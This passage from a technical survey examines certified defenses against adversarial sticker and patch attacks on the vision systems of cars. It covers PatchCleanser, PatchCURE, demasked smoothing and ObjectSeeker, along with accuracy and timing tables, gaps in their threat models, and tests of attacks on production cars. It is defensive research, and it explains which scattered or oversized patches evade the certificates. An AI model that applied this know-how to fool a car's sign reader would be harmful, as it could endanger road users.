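*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) challenges the assumption that all the changes lie close together. Its attack spreads small changes over several parts of the image, so that the wrong label persists when a mask hides some of them. Earlier attacks with scattered stickers were much less effective against PatchCleanser, because hiding one part often spoiled the effect of the rest.

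PatchCleanser's theorem requires a mask that hides every changed pixel, and no mask does this when the changes are widely scattered. DorPatch states that it drops this restriction. Its results show that the threat model leaves out a workable attack, but they do not break a certificate, because the theorem remains true for the attacks it covers.

They also report that PatchCleanser certified many of the wrong labels. They applied the two-mask test to the attacked images, although it proves something only about clean, labeled ones. A carmaker might run the same test on the road and trust any label that passes, in which case a DorPatch attack would lead it to trust a wrong label. Run-time certificates do not remove the problem, because the MRCert proof by Zhou and colleagues also assumes at most one patch of the permitted size.

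DorPatch includes a small physical test in which pieces of the pattern were pasted onto two printed photographs of street signs and filmed from 0.4 and 0.7 meters. The pattern covered 12% of the pixels, six times the usual 2%. Preparing and attaching it took about 30 minutes, compared with 5 minutes for a single patch, although attaching it took only one or two minutes. The test shows that the attack can survive printing, but not whether it would work on a road sign seen from a moving car.

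Defenders could add masks for several regions, but the number of mask combinations grows quickly. With three patches and 36 mask positions, PatchCleanser's certification test would need about 2.4 million distinct masked images. He et al. tried a partial version with two masks and a single round, but it restored little accuracy.

### What the pixel model leaves out

The threat model requires every pixel outside the patch to keep its original value. Cameras and image software do not respect this boundary. At 30 meters, the sticker in the camera example is about 7 pixels wide. Its edges rarely line up with the pixel grid, so it usually colors at least part of 8 pixels. The software then enlarges the 50-pixel crop to 224 pixels, a factor of 4.48. With bilinear interpolation, a common method, each new pixel is a blend of neighboring camera pixels. The sticker's colors therefore spread half a camera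 pixel further on each side and reach

(8 + 1) × 4.48 = 40 pixels,

not the 32 that its share of the sign suggests. This is exactly the 40-pixel patch that PatchCleanser's masks miss at a third of all positions. At 10 meters, the sticker reaches about 34 pixels. To stay within 32 pixels at a distance of 30 meters, it could be only 7.5 cm wide. Lens blur and video compression can spread its colors further still.

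The defender can allow for this spread by choosing a larger patch size, but some side effects of a sticker change the whole crop, so no mask can hide them. A bright sticker may cause the camera to reduce its exposure, which darkens every pixel. The sticker may also shift the detector's box by a few pixels, so that the crop shows a slightly different part of the scene.

Some attacks alter the whole face of a sign rather than a small patch of it. A projector or the near-infrared patterns of Kühr and colleagues can light the entire face, and a printed film or poster can cover it from edge to edge. A mask that covered these changes would also cover the sign.

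In other respects, the pixel model gives the attacker too much power. It lets the attacker choose any color for every pixel, separately for each image, while a printed sticker keeps the same pattern in every light and from every angle. Hingun and colleagues digitally added patches to photographs of 14,651 real road signs, matching the perspective and lighting of each photograph. Existing attacks on three object detectors failed on most of the images. Lighting and the position of the patch affected success most.

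In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) tested a single fixed patch from many views of the same scene. They built three-dimensional models of real places from photographs, attached the patch to an object and generated pictures from different distances and angles. In seven scenes where they also photographed a printed patch, the success rates in the models agreed with those in the photographs to 99.3%. A patch that worked from the view it was designed for often failed outside a narrow range around that view. Round and square patches performed about equally well, but larger ones succeeded more often. An attacker who needs a sticker to work throughout a car's approach therefore has a reason to make it larger than the certified size.

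### The certified area and real stickers

On the tightly cropped 75 cm sign, a 2% certificate covers a sticker of about 113 square centimeters. The two separate bars that misled classifiers on a "speed limit 35" sign took up 19% of the sign, more than nine times the certified share. Even against a single square with 19% of the pixels, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet would be between 20.5% and 46.1%, and two bars are harder to cover than one square.

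The 60 cm posters of Ma and colleagues are also too large for the certified square, as is a ring around the edge of a sign. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues cannot be compared with the square because their area has not been published. The black tape in McAfee's test fits because it is about 5 cm long, less than half the width of the square.

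## What certification costs in accuracy and computing time

A certified defense processes every sign a car encounters, but very few signs carry an adversarial sticker, so it loses accuracy and time almost entirely on ordinary signs. The defended model misclassifies some clean images that an undefended model gets right. It classifies others correctly but cannot certify those labels. It also takes longer to return a label.

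### Results on ImageNet

The upper half of the table, down to PatchCleanser, comes from the PatchCleanser paper. In 2022, Xiang and colleagues compared several defenses on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, running one picture at a time on an RTX 2080 Ti, a desktop graphics processor (GPU). The lower half adds later defenses against the same patch size, with times that Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured in *PATCHCURE* on an RTX A4000, a workstation GPU.

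| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Correct but not certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ResNet | 82.3% | none | 82.3% | 13 ms |
| None, ViT-B | 84.8% | none | 84.8% | 17 ms |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 42.4% | 12 ms |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 22.6% | 14 ms |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% | 44 ms |
| Derandomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 30.4% | 4,740 ms |
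| PatchCleanser, ViT-B | 83.9% | 62.1% | 21.8% | 672 ms |
| Column voting with ViT-B | 73.2% | 38.2% | 35.0% | 1,577 ms |
| PatchCURE, fast version | 78.3% | 44.2% | 34.1% | 10 ms |
| PatchCURE, middle version | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.3% | 32 ms |
| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout | 82.4% | 64.9% | 17.5% | as PatchCleanser |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% | 9.0% | not published |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 41.8% | not published |

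Times from the two halves are not directly comparable because they come from different GPUs. PatchCleanser took 672 ms on the older GPU and 461 ms on the newer one. Greedy Cutout changes only how the classifier is trained, so it does not add to PatchCleanser's running time.

CertMask has the highest certified accuracy in the table, but its proofs do not show that it returns the right label. Lyu and colleagues describe it as the more efficient method but give no run times. Processing its 1,176 masked copies would take about six seconds on the A4000, which runs an undefended ViT-B at 192 images a second.

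MRCert certifies fewer clean images because its certificate has to hold under more masks. Zhou and colleagues needed 34 hours on one GPU to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or about 2.4 seconds per image. They cite 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser. PatchCleanser's certification runs only in the laboratory, but a car using MRCert's run-time certificates would have to compute them on the road.

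### Why voting loses accuracy and masking takes time

BagCert and PatchCleanser classify almost the same share of images correctly without certifying them, 22.6% and 21.8%. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is therefore 39 points higher almost entirely because it classifies more clean images correctly.

The reason is how much of the image the classifier can use. A column 19 pixels wide leaves it 8.5% of the image, while one of PatchCleanser's masks leaves it 91.8%.

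PatchCleanser loses less accuracy than BagCert and PatchGuard but takes more computing time. BagCert and PatchGuard run their network once per image, while PatchCleanser runs it at least 36 times. In the PatchCURE experiments, PatchCleanser used about 68 times as much computation per clean image as the undefended network, because some clean images need a second round. Derandomized smoothing is both less accurate and slow, since it runs the network 224 times per image and shows it only a single column each time.

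Better networks have recovered much of the clean accuracy that voting defenses lost. Xiang and colleagues rebuilt PatchGuard with a transformer that analyzes the image in separate vertical strips. Clean accuracy rose from 54.6% to 76.9%, but certified accuracy fell from 26.0% to 23.1%, probably because a patch can affect a larger share of the features when the receptive fields are strips.

### PatchCleanser with fewer masks

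The simplest way to speed up PatchCleanser is to use fewer masks. With four masks instead of 36, Xiang and colleagues reduced the time per image from 672 to 79 ms. Clean accuracy dropped by only about one point, from 83.8% to 82.7%, but certified accuracy dropped from 62.2% to 44.3%. (These figures come from 5,000 test images, so they differ slightly from the table.)

With four masks, each mask hides about a third of the image. The model usually gives a clean image the same label under one mask, but a certificate requires the right label under every pair of masks, and a pair can hide almost two thirds of the image. Using fewer masks therefore mainly reduces the number of images that can be certified, which tests of accuracy on clean images would not reveal.

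### How PatchCURE combines the two approaches

PatchCURE reduces the work per mask by splitting a network into two parts. The first part has small receptive fields and runs once per image. The second part has large receptive fields and runs once for every mask, with the masks applied to internal features instead of pixels.

The main version uses ViT-B, which cuts the image into 14 by 14 tokens and has 12 attention layers. Normally, a single attacked token can influence all the others in the first layer. PatchCURE prevents this by letting tokens in the first k layers interact only within fixed groups, such as vertical strips two tokens wide. Each strip covers 32 pixels of the image's width, so a patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most

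⌈(32 + 32 − 1)/32⌉ = 2 neighboring strips.

The image has seven strips, so six masks, each covering two neighboring strips, are enough to hide the patch's influence wherever it is. PatchCURE uses these masks to apply PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to the features. PatchCleanser's proof still holds because the mask that hides the patch's influence leaves the same features with or without the patch.

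If all six masked copies agree, the network runs k layers once and the other 12 − k layers six times. With k = 6, that makes 6 + 6 × 6 = 42 layer runs instead of 12, or 3.5 times the usual computation. The measured figure is 4.3 times, probably in large part because of second rounds. With k = 12, the network repeats only an average and a simple final classifier, which take negligible computation. With k = 0, the whole network runs for every mask, as in PatchCleanser.

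The shape of the groups determines how many masks the defense needs and how much each one hides. Strips two tokens wide need six masks, which each hide 29% of the features. Strips one token wide need 12 masks, and blocks of two by two tokens need 36, which hide only 8% each. These are some of the operating points that Xiang and colleagues measured:

| Groups in the first part | Layers in the first part (k) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
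|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strips, two tokens wide | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 10 ms |
| Strips, two tokens wide | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 21 ms |
| Strips, two tokens wide | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 32 ms |
| Strips, two tokens wide | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 54 ms |
| Strips, one token wide | 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 10 ms |
| Strips, one token wide | 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 117 ms |
| Blocks, two by two | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 10 ms |
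| Blocks, two by two | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 433 ms |

On the same GPU, an undefended ViT-B was 83.7% accurate and took 7.5 ms. The fastest strip version lost 5.4 points of clean accuracy. Most of that loss comes from the restricted attention, since a network with the same strips but no defense was 79.4% accurate.

Splitting the network earlier improves clean accuracy but hardly changes certified accuracy if the strips stay the same, because two masks can still hide four of the seven strips. Certifying more than half of the images took more and smaller masks, and at least 80 ms. PatchCURE has no clear advantage in that range, since a version of PatchCleanser with fewer masks certified 55.1% in 83 ms, more than PatchCURE's one-token strips certified in 117 ms. PatchCURE's advantage is below about 50 ms, where the earlier defenses had far lower accuracy.

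Strips may work poorly on road signs, because two of them can cover most of the digits on a speed limit sign. PatchCURE's experiments did not include signs. On SVHN's house numbers, the version with k = 6 classified 95.7% of clean images correctly but certified only 33.8%.

### Thirty frames a second

A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves about 33 ms per frame, and detection, tracking and planning need part of that time. PatchCURE's middle version would use all 33 ms for a single sign, and PatchCleanser's 461 ms would span about 14 frames.

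The computation also grows with the number of signs in view, because PatchCleanser's first round runs the classifier 36 times per sign in each frame. At 30 frames per second, that is 1,080 runs per second for each sign. Three signs would need 3,240 runs per second, which would occupy 17 A4000 GPUs at 192 runs per second each.

These times are averages over clean images, and an attacker can make them longer. A sticker that forces PatchCleanser into its worst case of 666 runs would delay the label by about 3.5 seconds on the A4000, during which a car at 45 miles per hour travels 70 meters. The proof guarantees the correct label on a certified image but sets no useful limit on the time, so the label could come too late for the car to stop. Challenger masking needs at most 71 runs, which would take about 0.4 seconds, during which the car would travel 7 meters.

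Computers in cars may be slower than workstations. *PatchBlock* (2026) describes an empirical defense that took 0.33 seconds on a laptop and 1.38 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer. If PatchCURE also ran about four times slower in a car than on a workstation, its middle version would need nearly 140 ms per sign. Memory is another constraint. PatchCleanser used 2.3 gigabytes in the PatchCURE experiments, compared with 0.36 gigabytes for the undefended network.

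### Ways to save time

Processing images in batches usually makes a GPU more efficient, but it speeds up PatchCleanser very little. Increasing the batch from one image to 32 raised the speed of an undefended ViT-B from 113 to 200 images a second, but that of PatchCleanser only from 2.0 to 2.1. The masked copies of one image probably keep the GPU busy already. More GPUs would help, since the masked copies in a round do not depend on each other. Batching leaves the guarantee unchanged, because the defense carries out the same computation on each image.

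Large batches can also make a defense look faster than it would be in a car. Salman and colleagues timed column voting on batches of 1,024 images, which a camera running at 30 frames per second would need 34 seconds to record. Their most accurate version took 58.7 seconds per batch, or 57 ms per image. In the later PatchCURE test, which used a different GPU, a single image took 1,577 ms.

Salman and colleagues also found a way to reduce computing time that does not depend on batches. Using a column at every tenth position instead of every position cut the time for a batch from 31.5 to 3.2 seconds. Clean accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.3% and certified accuracy from 38.3% to 36.9%. The certificate remains valid as long as the defender recounts how many of the remaining columns a patch can touch.

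PatchCleanser gives the same kind of guarantee with a smaller classifier, but it usually certifies fewer images. On ImageNet, replacing ViT-B with a ResNet-50 made PatchCleanser five times faster but lowered certified accuracy from 61.1% to 53.1%.

Sign classifiers can save much more computation because they work on small crops. The computation in a convolutional network is roughly proportional to the number of pixels. A 32 by 32 crop has 1/49 of the pixels of a 224 by 224 image, so 36 masked crops need less computation than one full-size image. On the A4000, which ran ResNet-50 on 296 full-size images a second, the 36 crops would take about 2.5 ms per sign. By the same estimate, crops of 128 by 128 pixels would take 40 ms. Saxena and colleagues used both crop sizes.

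GPUs are often less efficient on tiny images, so the real times would be longer. But masking a few small crops within the 33 ms frame time looks feasible on a workstation GPU, though it would not from the ImageNet times alone. The worst case, 666 crops, would take 46 ms per sign, which is longer than a frame.

Xiang and colleagues suggest running PatchCleanser on only some video frames. The effect on the guarantee depends on what the car does with the other frames. If an undefended classifier labels them and the car acts on those labels, an attacker only has to fool that classifier. A single wrong label could have a lasting effect in a commercial sign reader that stores signs in memory.

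The car could instead wait for a checked frame and keep that frame's label until the next check. The guarantee then applies to every label the car uses, provided that the tracker attaches each label to the right sign. No image certificate covers that step. Waiting for checks also delays the labels. At 461 ms per check, a car at 45 miles per hour travels about 9 meters between checks and completes about six checks over the last 60 meters before a sign.

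### Ordinary errors and rare attacks

A defense that lowers clean accuracy by one point causes errors every day, while attacks may be very rare. Let q be the share of sign readings in which someone has put a sticker within the threat model on the sign. Further, let

- e₀ and e₁ be the error rates on ordinary signs without and with the defense,
- a₀ and a₁ be the error rates on attacked signs without and with the defense.

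The expected error rate is (1 − q)e₀ + qa₀ without the defense and (1 − q)e₁ + qa₁ with it. The defense reduces the total number of errors if

q(a₀ − a₁) > (1 − q)(e₁ − e₀).

The left side is the rate of attack errors the defense prevents, and the right side is the rate of ordinary errors it adds. A certified accuracy of c means a₁ is at most 1 − c, if the attacked signs resemble the test images.

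In a hypothetical example, a fleet of cars reads one million signs, ten of which carry adversarial stickers. The undefended classifier misreads 1% of ordinary signs and 90% of attacked ones. The defense has a certified accuracy of 60%, so it misreads at most 40% of attacked signs, but it also misreads 2% of ordinary ones.

| | Errors on ordinary signs | Errors on attacked signs |
|---|---|---|
| Without the defense | about 10,000 | 9 |
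| With the defense | about 20,000 | at most 4 |

If ten in every million sign readings involve a sticker, the defense prevents at least five attack errors per million readings and adds about 10,000 ordinary ones. It would then be worthwhile only if an attack error did at least 2,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one. If all errors were equally harmful, at least one sign in 51 would have to carry a sticker for the defense to be worthwhile. On German signs, PatchCleanser with mask-aware training raised the ordinary error rate by 5.5 percentage points instead of one, so the threshold there would probably be higher.

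An error caused by an adversarial sticker can do much more harm than an ordinary misreading. Many ordinary misreadings last only a frame or two, and a later frame or a map can correct them. A sticker can mislead the classifier throughout the approach and affect every car that passes. The attacker also chooses the sign, and would rather target a stop sign at a busy junction than a parking sign. But some of the errors that a masking defense adds can also be harmful, since masks over the digits can make the classifier mistake one speed limit for another.

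The frequency of attacks, q, is hard to estimate and may change. Attackers have more reason to put up stickers if they know that a common car model has no defense, so a low number of past attacks is weak evidence of how often an undefended fleet would be attacked. The rate of accidental errors does not depend on the carmaker's decisions in this way.

A carmaker could also run the defense alongside the undefended classifier and have the car follow the more cautious label when the two disagree. The car would then stop at every stop sign that the defense certifies. As with the cautious policy after an alarm, a sticker could still make the car brake for a false stop sign. Even without an attack, the car would slow down unnecessarily whenever either classifier mistakenly chose a more cautious label.

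## Certificates for whole road scenes

A sign classifier returns one label, which is either certified or not. Other vision models in a car describe the whole scene, including which pixels show road, what kinds of objects are in view, where each object is and where the lane runs. A sticker almost always changes some part of this description, if only at the pixels it covers, so a certificate for the whole description would almost never hold. Researchers therefore certify each part of the output separately and count the certified parts.

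| Task | Output | What a recovery certificate guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation | a class for every pixel | one pixel keeps the class it has on the clean image | the other pixels |
| Multi-label classification | a yes or no for every label on a list | one yes or no is correct | where the object is |
| Object detection | labeled boxes around objects | a box with the right label overlaps a given object | false boxes and oversized boxes |
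| Lane detection | a curve for each lane line | no published certificate | the position of the lane |

### Labeling every pixel

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced demasked smoothing, the first certified patch defense for segmentation. In one test, a patch on a car's rear window covered 1% of the image and changed the labels of a large part of it.

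PatchCleanser's double masking does not carry over directly, because segmentation also needs a label for every pixel under the mask. Demasked smoothing fills in those pixels first. For certified recovery, it takes four steps:

1. It divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five masked copies. The first copy shows only columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second only columns 2, 7, 12 and so on. Each column is visible in exactly one copy.
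2. An inpainting model, a network that completes damaged pictures, fills in the hidden four fifths of each copy.
3. An ordinary segmentation network labels every pixel of the five completed pictures.
4. Each pixel gets the class with the most votes.

A patch can touch at most two neighboring columns, so it can affect at most two of the five copies. If all five copies label a pixel "road", at least three still do so after any attack, and "road" wins. More generally, if a patch can affect T copies, the defense needs

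K ≥ 2T + 1

copies, and a pixel has a certificate if all K of them agree on its class. The proof holds for any inpainting model and any segmentation network, because neither receives a single patch pixel in the unaffected copies.

For certified detection, the defense hides one strip of the image at a time, and the strips together form a covering mask set. It keeps the network's original labels and raises an alert at every pixel where a completed copy disagrees with them. The proof is the same as for comparing masked copies of a sign, applied to each pixel separately.

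Yatsura and colleagues tested both versions on ADE20K (2,000 validation images, 150 classes) and COCO-Stuff-10K (1,000 images, 171 classes). Neither dataset is specific to driving scenes. The table gives the results with column masks. The certified figures are the average share of an image's pixels that are both correctly classified and certified. Mean IoU measures how well the predicted area of each class overlaps the true area, averaged over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as "road".

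| Dataset | Network | Detection, 1% patch: certified | Detection: false alerts | Recovery, 0.5% patch: certified | Mean IoU, no defense | Mean IoU, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | BEiT-B | 63.6% | 20.0% | 46.2% | 53.1% | 24.9% |
| ADE20K | Swin-B | 61.4% | 20.3% | 46.1% | 48.1% | 22.4% |
| ADE20K | PSPNet | 60.6% | 20.1% | 44.9% | 44.4% | 19.2% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | PSPNet | 47.1% | 21.4% | 29.5% | 37.8% | 21.9% |
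| COCO-Stuff-10K | DeepLab v3 | 46.6% | 21.9% | 28.7% | 37.8% | 23.1% |

In the detection version, BEiT-B labels 83.6% of clean ADE20K pixels correctly, but only 63.6% if false alerts count as errors. Xiang and colleagues criticize both demasked smoothing and ViP for leaving false alerts out of their clean results.

The recovery version raises no alerts, but it replaces the network's output with the vote, and mean IoU on ADE20K falls by more than half. Rows work worse than columns, probably because a column usually crosses the horizon and so contains a piece of most of the background. With BEiT-B, rows certified 31.7% of pixels for recovery.

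The results depend heavily on the inpainting. In a test on 200 ADE20K images with a Swin network, the recovery version certified 47.1% of pixels with inpainting and 18.6% when the hidden columns stayed black, because the network treated the black areas as objects. Yatsura and colleagues expect better inpainting models to improve the results without any change to the defense.

The share of certified pixels can also overstate how well a method segments a scene. On the same 200 images, a direct adaptation of column voting certified 28.0% of pixels but had a mean IoU of only 0.4%, because it labeled most of each image "wall", a common class in ADE20K.

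Like other voting defenses, the recovery version can issue run-time certificates. A round-trip certificate for a pixel has to cover two patches, which takes nine copies instead of five. With BEiT-B and a patch size of 0.1% of the image, 42.0% of ADE20K pixels met this condition.

Certifying the 2,000 ADE20K images for recovery took 1.2 hours on five data-center GPUs, or about 2.2 seconds per image. A camera running at 30 frames per second records about 65 frames in that time.

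### Pixels under the patch

The recovery proof applies to pixels under the patch as well as those beside it. If a pixel of the clean image has a certificate, its predicted class stays the same even when the patch covers it. The defended model then labels a sticker on the asphalt as "road", which is the right answer for driving if the sticker is flat.

No defense or person can recover a small object that the patch covers completely, because the picture looks the same whether or not the object is behind the patch.

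The same guarantee also makes the defended model miss small objects that are really there. In the earlier camera example, a square patch covering 0.5% of the frame is 102 pixels wide, and a person half a meter wide standing 10 meters ahead is 100 pixels wide. With column masks, the proof holds for a patch of any height, so it also covers the person (leaving aside the shadow on the ground). Every pixel certified on the empty road must keep its label when the person steps into view, so the model is guaranteed to miss the person at those pixels.

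Anything narrower than a column is visible in at most two of the five copies. In the others, the inpainting model replaces it with background, so background wins the vote.

The results on clean images fit this explanation. For classes that usually fill more than a fifth of the picture, such as road, building and sky, BEiT-B correctly labeled 70.9% of the pixels without a defense and 60.8% with the recovery version. Averaged over all classes, the figure fell from 64.5% to 29.8%, and only 13.0% of pixels were certified. Traffic signs count as small objects because a 75 cm sign is narrower than the 102-pixel column until the car is within 15 meters.

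The detection version avoids this problem because the original network still labels the person. However, the person's pixels would get an alert, and the car would have to determine whether the alert means a person or a sticker. In their survey, Xiang and colleagues suggest using depth information where certification from camera images fails. A depth sensor could help distinguish the two, since a sticker on the road is flat.

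### Which objects are in the image

A multi-label classifier has the simpler task of stating which objects on a fixed list appear in the image, without locating them. *PatchDEMUX* treats each label as a separate yes-or-no classification and applies a single-label defense to each one. With PatchCleanser as that defense, a "yes" for "traffic light" is certified if it passes the usual two-mask test on the clean image. All the labels can share the same masked copies of the image, so a list of 80 labels takes little more computation than a list of one.

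An image can have certificates for some labels and not for others. The evaluation counts every present label without a certificate as missed and every absent label without one as falsely reported. This gives two lower bounds that no patch within the threat model can break:

certified recall = certified present labels / all present labels

certified precision = certified present labels / (certified present labels + uncertified absent labels).

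These bounds are pessimistic because they assume that one patch can attack every uncertified label at once. Suppose an image contains a stop sign, a traffic light and a person, and none of the three labels has a certificate. If the first two are vulnerable only to a patch on the left and the third only to a patch on the right, one patch can remove at most two of them. *PatchDEMUX* records the vulnerable positions for each label, finds the position that endangers the most labels, and counts the remaining labels as safe. In this example, certified recall rises from zero to one third. But this guarantees only that at least one of the three labels survives. The attacker chooses the patch's position, so a car could not rely on the surviving label being the person.

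The main test used about 41,000 images from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 labels, and patches covering 2% of the image. On clean images, average precision, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall, was 91.1% without the defense and 85.3% with it. Certified average precision was 41.8%, or 44.9% when patch positions were taken into account. On PASCAL VOC, which has 20 labels, the defended model's average precision was 92.6% on clean images, and its certified average precision was 56.0%.

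On MS-COCO, certified precision was 95.7% at a setting that guarantees recognition of a quarter of the objects, and 56.0% at one that guarantees half. At the second setting, up to 44% of the reported labels could be false under attack. *PatchDEMUX* attributes much of the loss to small objects, which the masks can hide completely. Using 16 masks instead of 36 lowered average precision by at most two points.

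*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certifies that a hiding patch cannot make a given object disappear from the output of a detector that draws boxes. The defense draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, hides each side of each line in turn, and runs an ordinary detector on the rest. Any line that misses the patch gives a view without it, so the defense needs no estimate of the patch's size. It then merges the boxes from all 120 views with those from the full image. Against a patch covering 1% of the image, a version with a Swin network certified 68.0% of PASCAL VOC objects when the patch was far from the object, but only 22.5% when the patch could lie on top of it. The certificate requires only that a box with the right label overlap any part of the object, and the box may be far too large. It also does not rule out false objects, such as a poster detected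 as a speed limit sign, because the defense keeps every box from the full image.

### Lane lines and steering

Nobody appears to have published a certified patch defense for lane detection or steering. The 2023 survey by Xiang and colleagues lists certified defenses for classification, object detection and segmentation, but none for lanes. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes an empirical defense that detected most attacks, though somewhat fewer when the attacker took the defense into account.

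Some researchers have proved bounds on steering networks for other kinds of change. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) considers small changes to the whole image. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, used bound propagation to limit how far fog, night or low sun can shift the steering of small networks in a driving simulator. They rendered each view of the road twice, in clear and in bad conditions, and blended the two:

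x(s) = x_clear + s (x_bad − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The proof then has to cover only one unknown number per view. The proof showed that a network could be safe at both ends of that number's range and still have its worst case in between. A patch is much harder to cover, because even one filling a tenth of the smallest network's input of 84 by 28 pixels would require the proof to allow for about 700 independent color values.

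Lane detection also differs from the other tasks in its output, which is a curve fitted to the pixels classified as lane markings. Certifying most of these pixels would not be enough, because a few wrong ones at the far end can tilt the whole curve. A tilt of one degree moves the lane half a meter at a distance of 30 meters.

Lane lines are also thin and long. In the camera example, a line 15 cm wide is only 10 pixels wide at 30 meters, and the stretch that matters for steering runs for tens of meters. A road patch can cover most of that stretch. If the full-size Dirty Road Patch (5.4 by 36 meters) begins 10 meters ahead of a camera mounted 1.3 meters above a flat road, it fills about 6.5% of the frame and is 1,080 pixels wide at its near edge. Demasked smoothing needs at least five columns for recovery, but columns that wide would divide the frame into only two. A mask large enough to hide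 the patch would also hide both lane lines from 10 to 46 meters ahead.

The eight-piece version by Sato and colleagues has pieces of 1.8 by 7.2 meters. With column masks, the condition K ≥ 2T + 1 would require at least 2 × 8 × 2 + 1 = 33 copies, each showing about 3% of the picture.

Voting might still work against a small sticker. Suppose five masked and completed copies each give a position for the lane center 20 meters ahead, and the software takes the median. If a patch can affect at most two copies, the median stays within the range of the five clean values, because at least three of them don't change. If the clean values lie within 10 cm of each other, no permitted sticker can move the output by more than 10 cm. How often they would be that close is an open question, since the inpainting model would have to redraw most of each line.

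### What a lane certificate would have to state

A useful certificate would limit the position of the car, because the usual scores for lane detection can be misleading. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* found that the model with the highest robustness by conventional scores had the lowest when its output steered a simulated car. If y(t) is the car's sideways distance from the lane center at time t, the certificate would have to prove that

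|y(t)| ≤ b for every permitted road patch, every pattern on it and every time t up to T.

Here b is the room on each side of a centered car, which is half the difference between the lane's width and the car's. Ghalan and colleagues use a lane 3.5 meters wide and a car 2.164 meters wide, so b is 0.668 meters. Permitted patch sizes would have to be specified in meters on the road, since the same patch takes up more of the image as the car approaches. The proof would also have to cover whole sequences of images, because each steering error changes the next view.

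Ghalan and colleagues simplify this last problem by bounding the steering error in each frame and using the car's motion to convert it into a distance. If the front wheels are off by a constant small angle Δδ, in radians, for T seconds at speed v, a car with wheelbase L (the distance between its axles) drifts sideways by

y(T) = v²T²Δδ / (2L).

For their simulated car at 20 miles per hour, the largest safe steering error is 0.84 degrees for an error lasting about 1.85 seconds. The limit shrinks quickly as speed increases. At 45 miles per hour, with the 2.5-second reaction time and the 0.735-meter highway limit that Sato and colleagues used, the same formula allows only 0.1 degrees. A certificate would have to guarantee that the steering error stays within that margin while the patch covers much of the visible lane.

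Large patches limit what any method can guarantee, as with speed-limit signs that differ only in a small area. Suppose roadworks have shifted the lane markings sideways by a distance s along a short stretch of road, and a permitted patch could cover that stretch. The picture of the shifted lane is then also a picture of the original lane with a patch on it. If the certificate guarantees an error of at most e for both roads, the software's single answer must lie within e of both lane centers, so e is at least s/2. For a shift of one meter, the error bound is at least half a meter, which is three quarters of the 0.668 meters before any other error is counted.

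## How far certificates bear on realistic attackers

In their 2023 survey, Xiang and colleagues argue that driving systems cannot tolerate unexpected failures, and they expect certified robustness to become a standard for AI-powered vehicles. The case for relying on these defenses in a car has four premises:

1. Sticker attacks threaten vehicles that people drive today.
2. The threat model covers the stickers that attackers would use.
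3. Certified accuracy on test images carries over to signs on the road.
4. Protecting the label in one frame protects the driving.

Premise 2 is only partly true, because the square patch usually certified, 2% of the image, is large enough to cover a short strip of tape but not two wide bars, a poster or a road patch. The other three need separate evidence.

### Attacks on production cars

Wang and colleagues (2025) tested four borrowed or rented cars from model years 2023 and 2024, whereas most attack papers test networks that the researchers run themselves. To protect the manufacturers, they list five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four they used. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits and one read both.

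The team tested three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector: RP2, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, and the attack by Jia and Lu. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three. The team knew nothing about the cars' software and computed the patterns on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. The four cars had five sign-reading functions, which made 30 combinations of function, attack and detector. For each combination, the team drove past the sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

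| Attack | Success on unfamiliar detectors in the original paper | Combinations that hid the sign from a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and Lu | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 failed every time, for an overall success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes hid stop signs from the car that read both types of sign, but that car still read every attacked speed limit sign. Jia and Lu had reported fooling an unnamed production car, but their attack failed on all four cars here.

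The low average does little to protect owners of the vulnerable model, because an attacker could rent the same model and test patterns in an empty car park until one works.

The test may also have missed some attacks, because a pattern that works in 30% of runs fails three times in a row about a third of the time. The sign readers had far more time than usual, since a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 meters before a sign at 5 miles per hour, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour. The team estimates that the results represent at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four.

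A successful attack in this test kept a symbol from appearing on the dashboard, but the driver could still see the sign. The danger is greater in cars that respond to signs without the driver's input.

These experiments covered only hidden signs, whereas a certificate for a sign classifier concerns changed labels. The evidence for changed labels in production cars is older, such as McAfee's test of a taped speed limit sign on two Teslas built in 2016. The evidence for false signs is recent and strong. The posters of Ma and colleagues fooled two production cars in almost every run, and the team moved each car away between runs to clear the previous sign from its memory. Premise 1 is therefore best supported for false signs, which classifier certificates usually do not cover.

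### What an attacker has to invest

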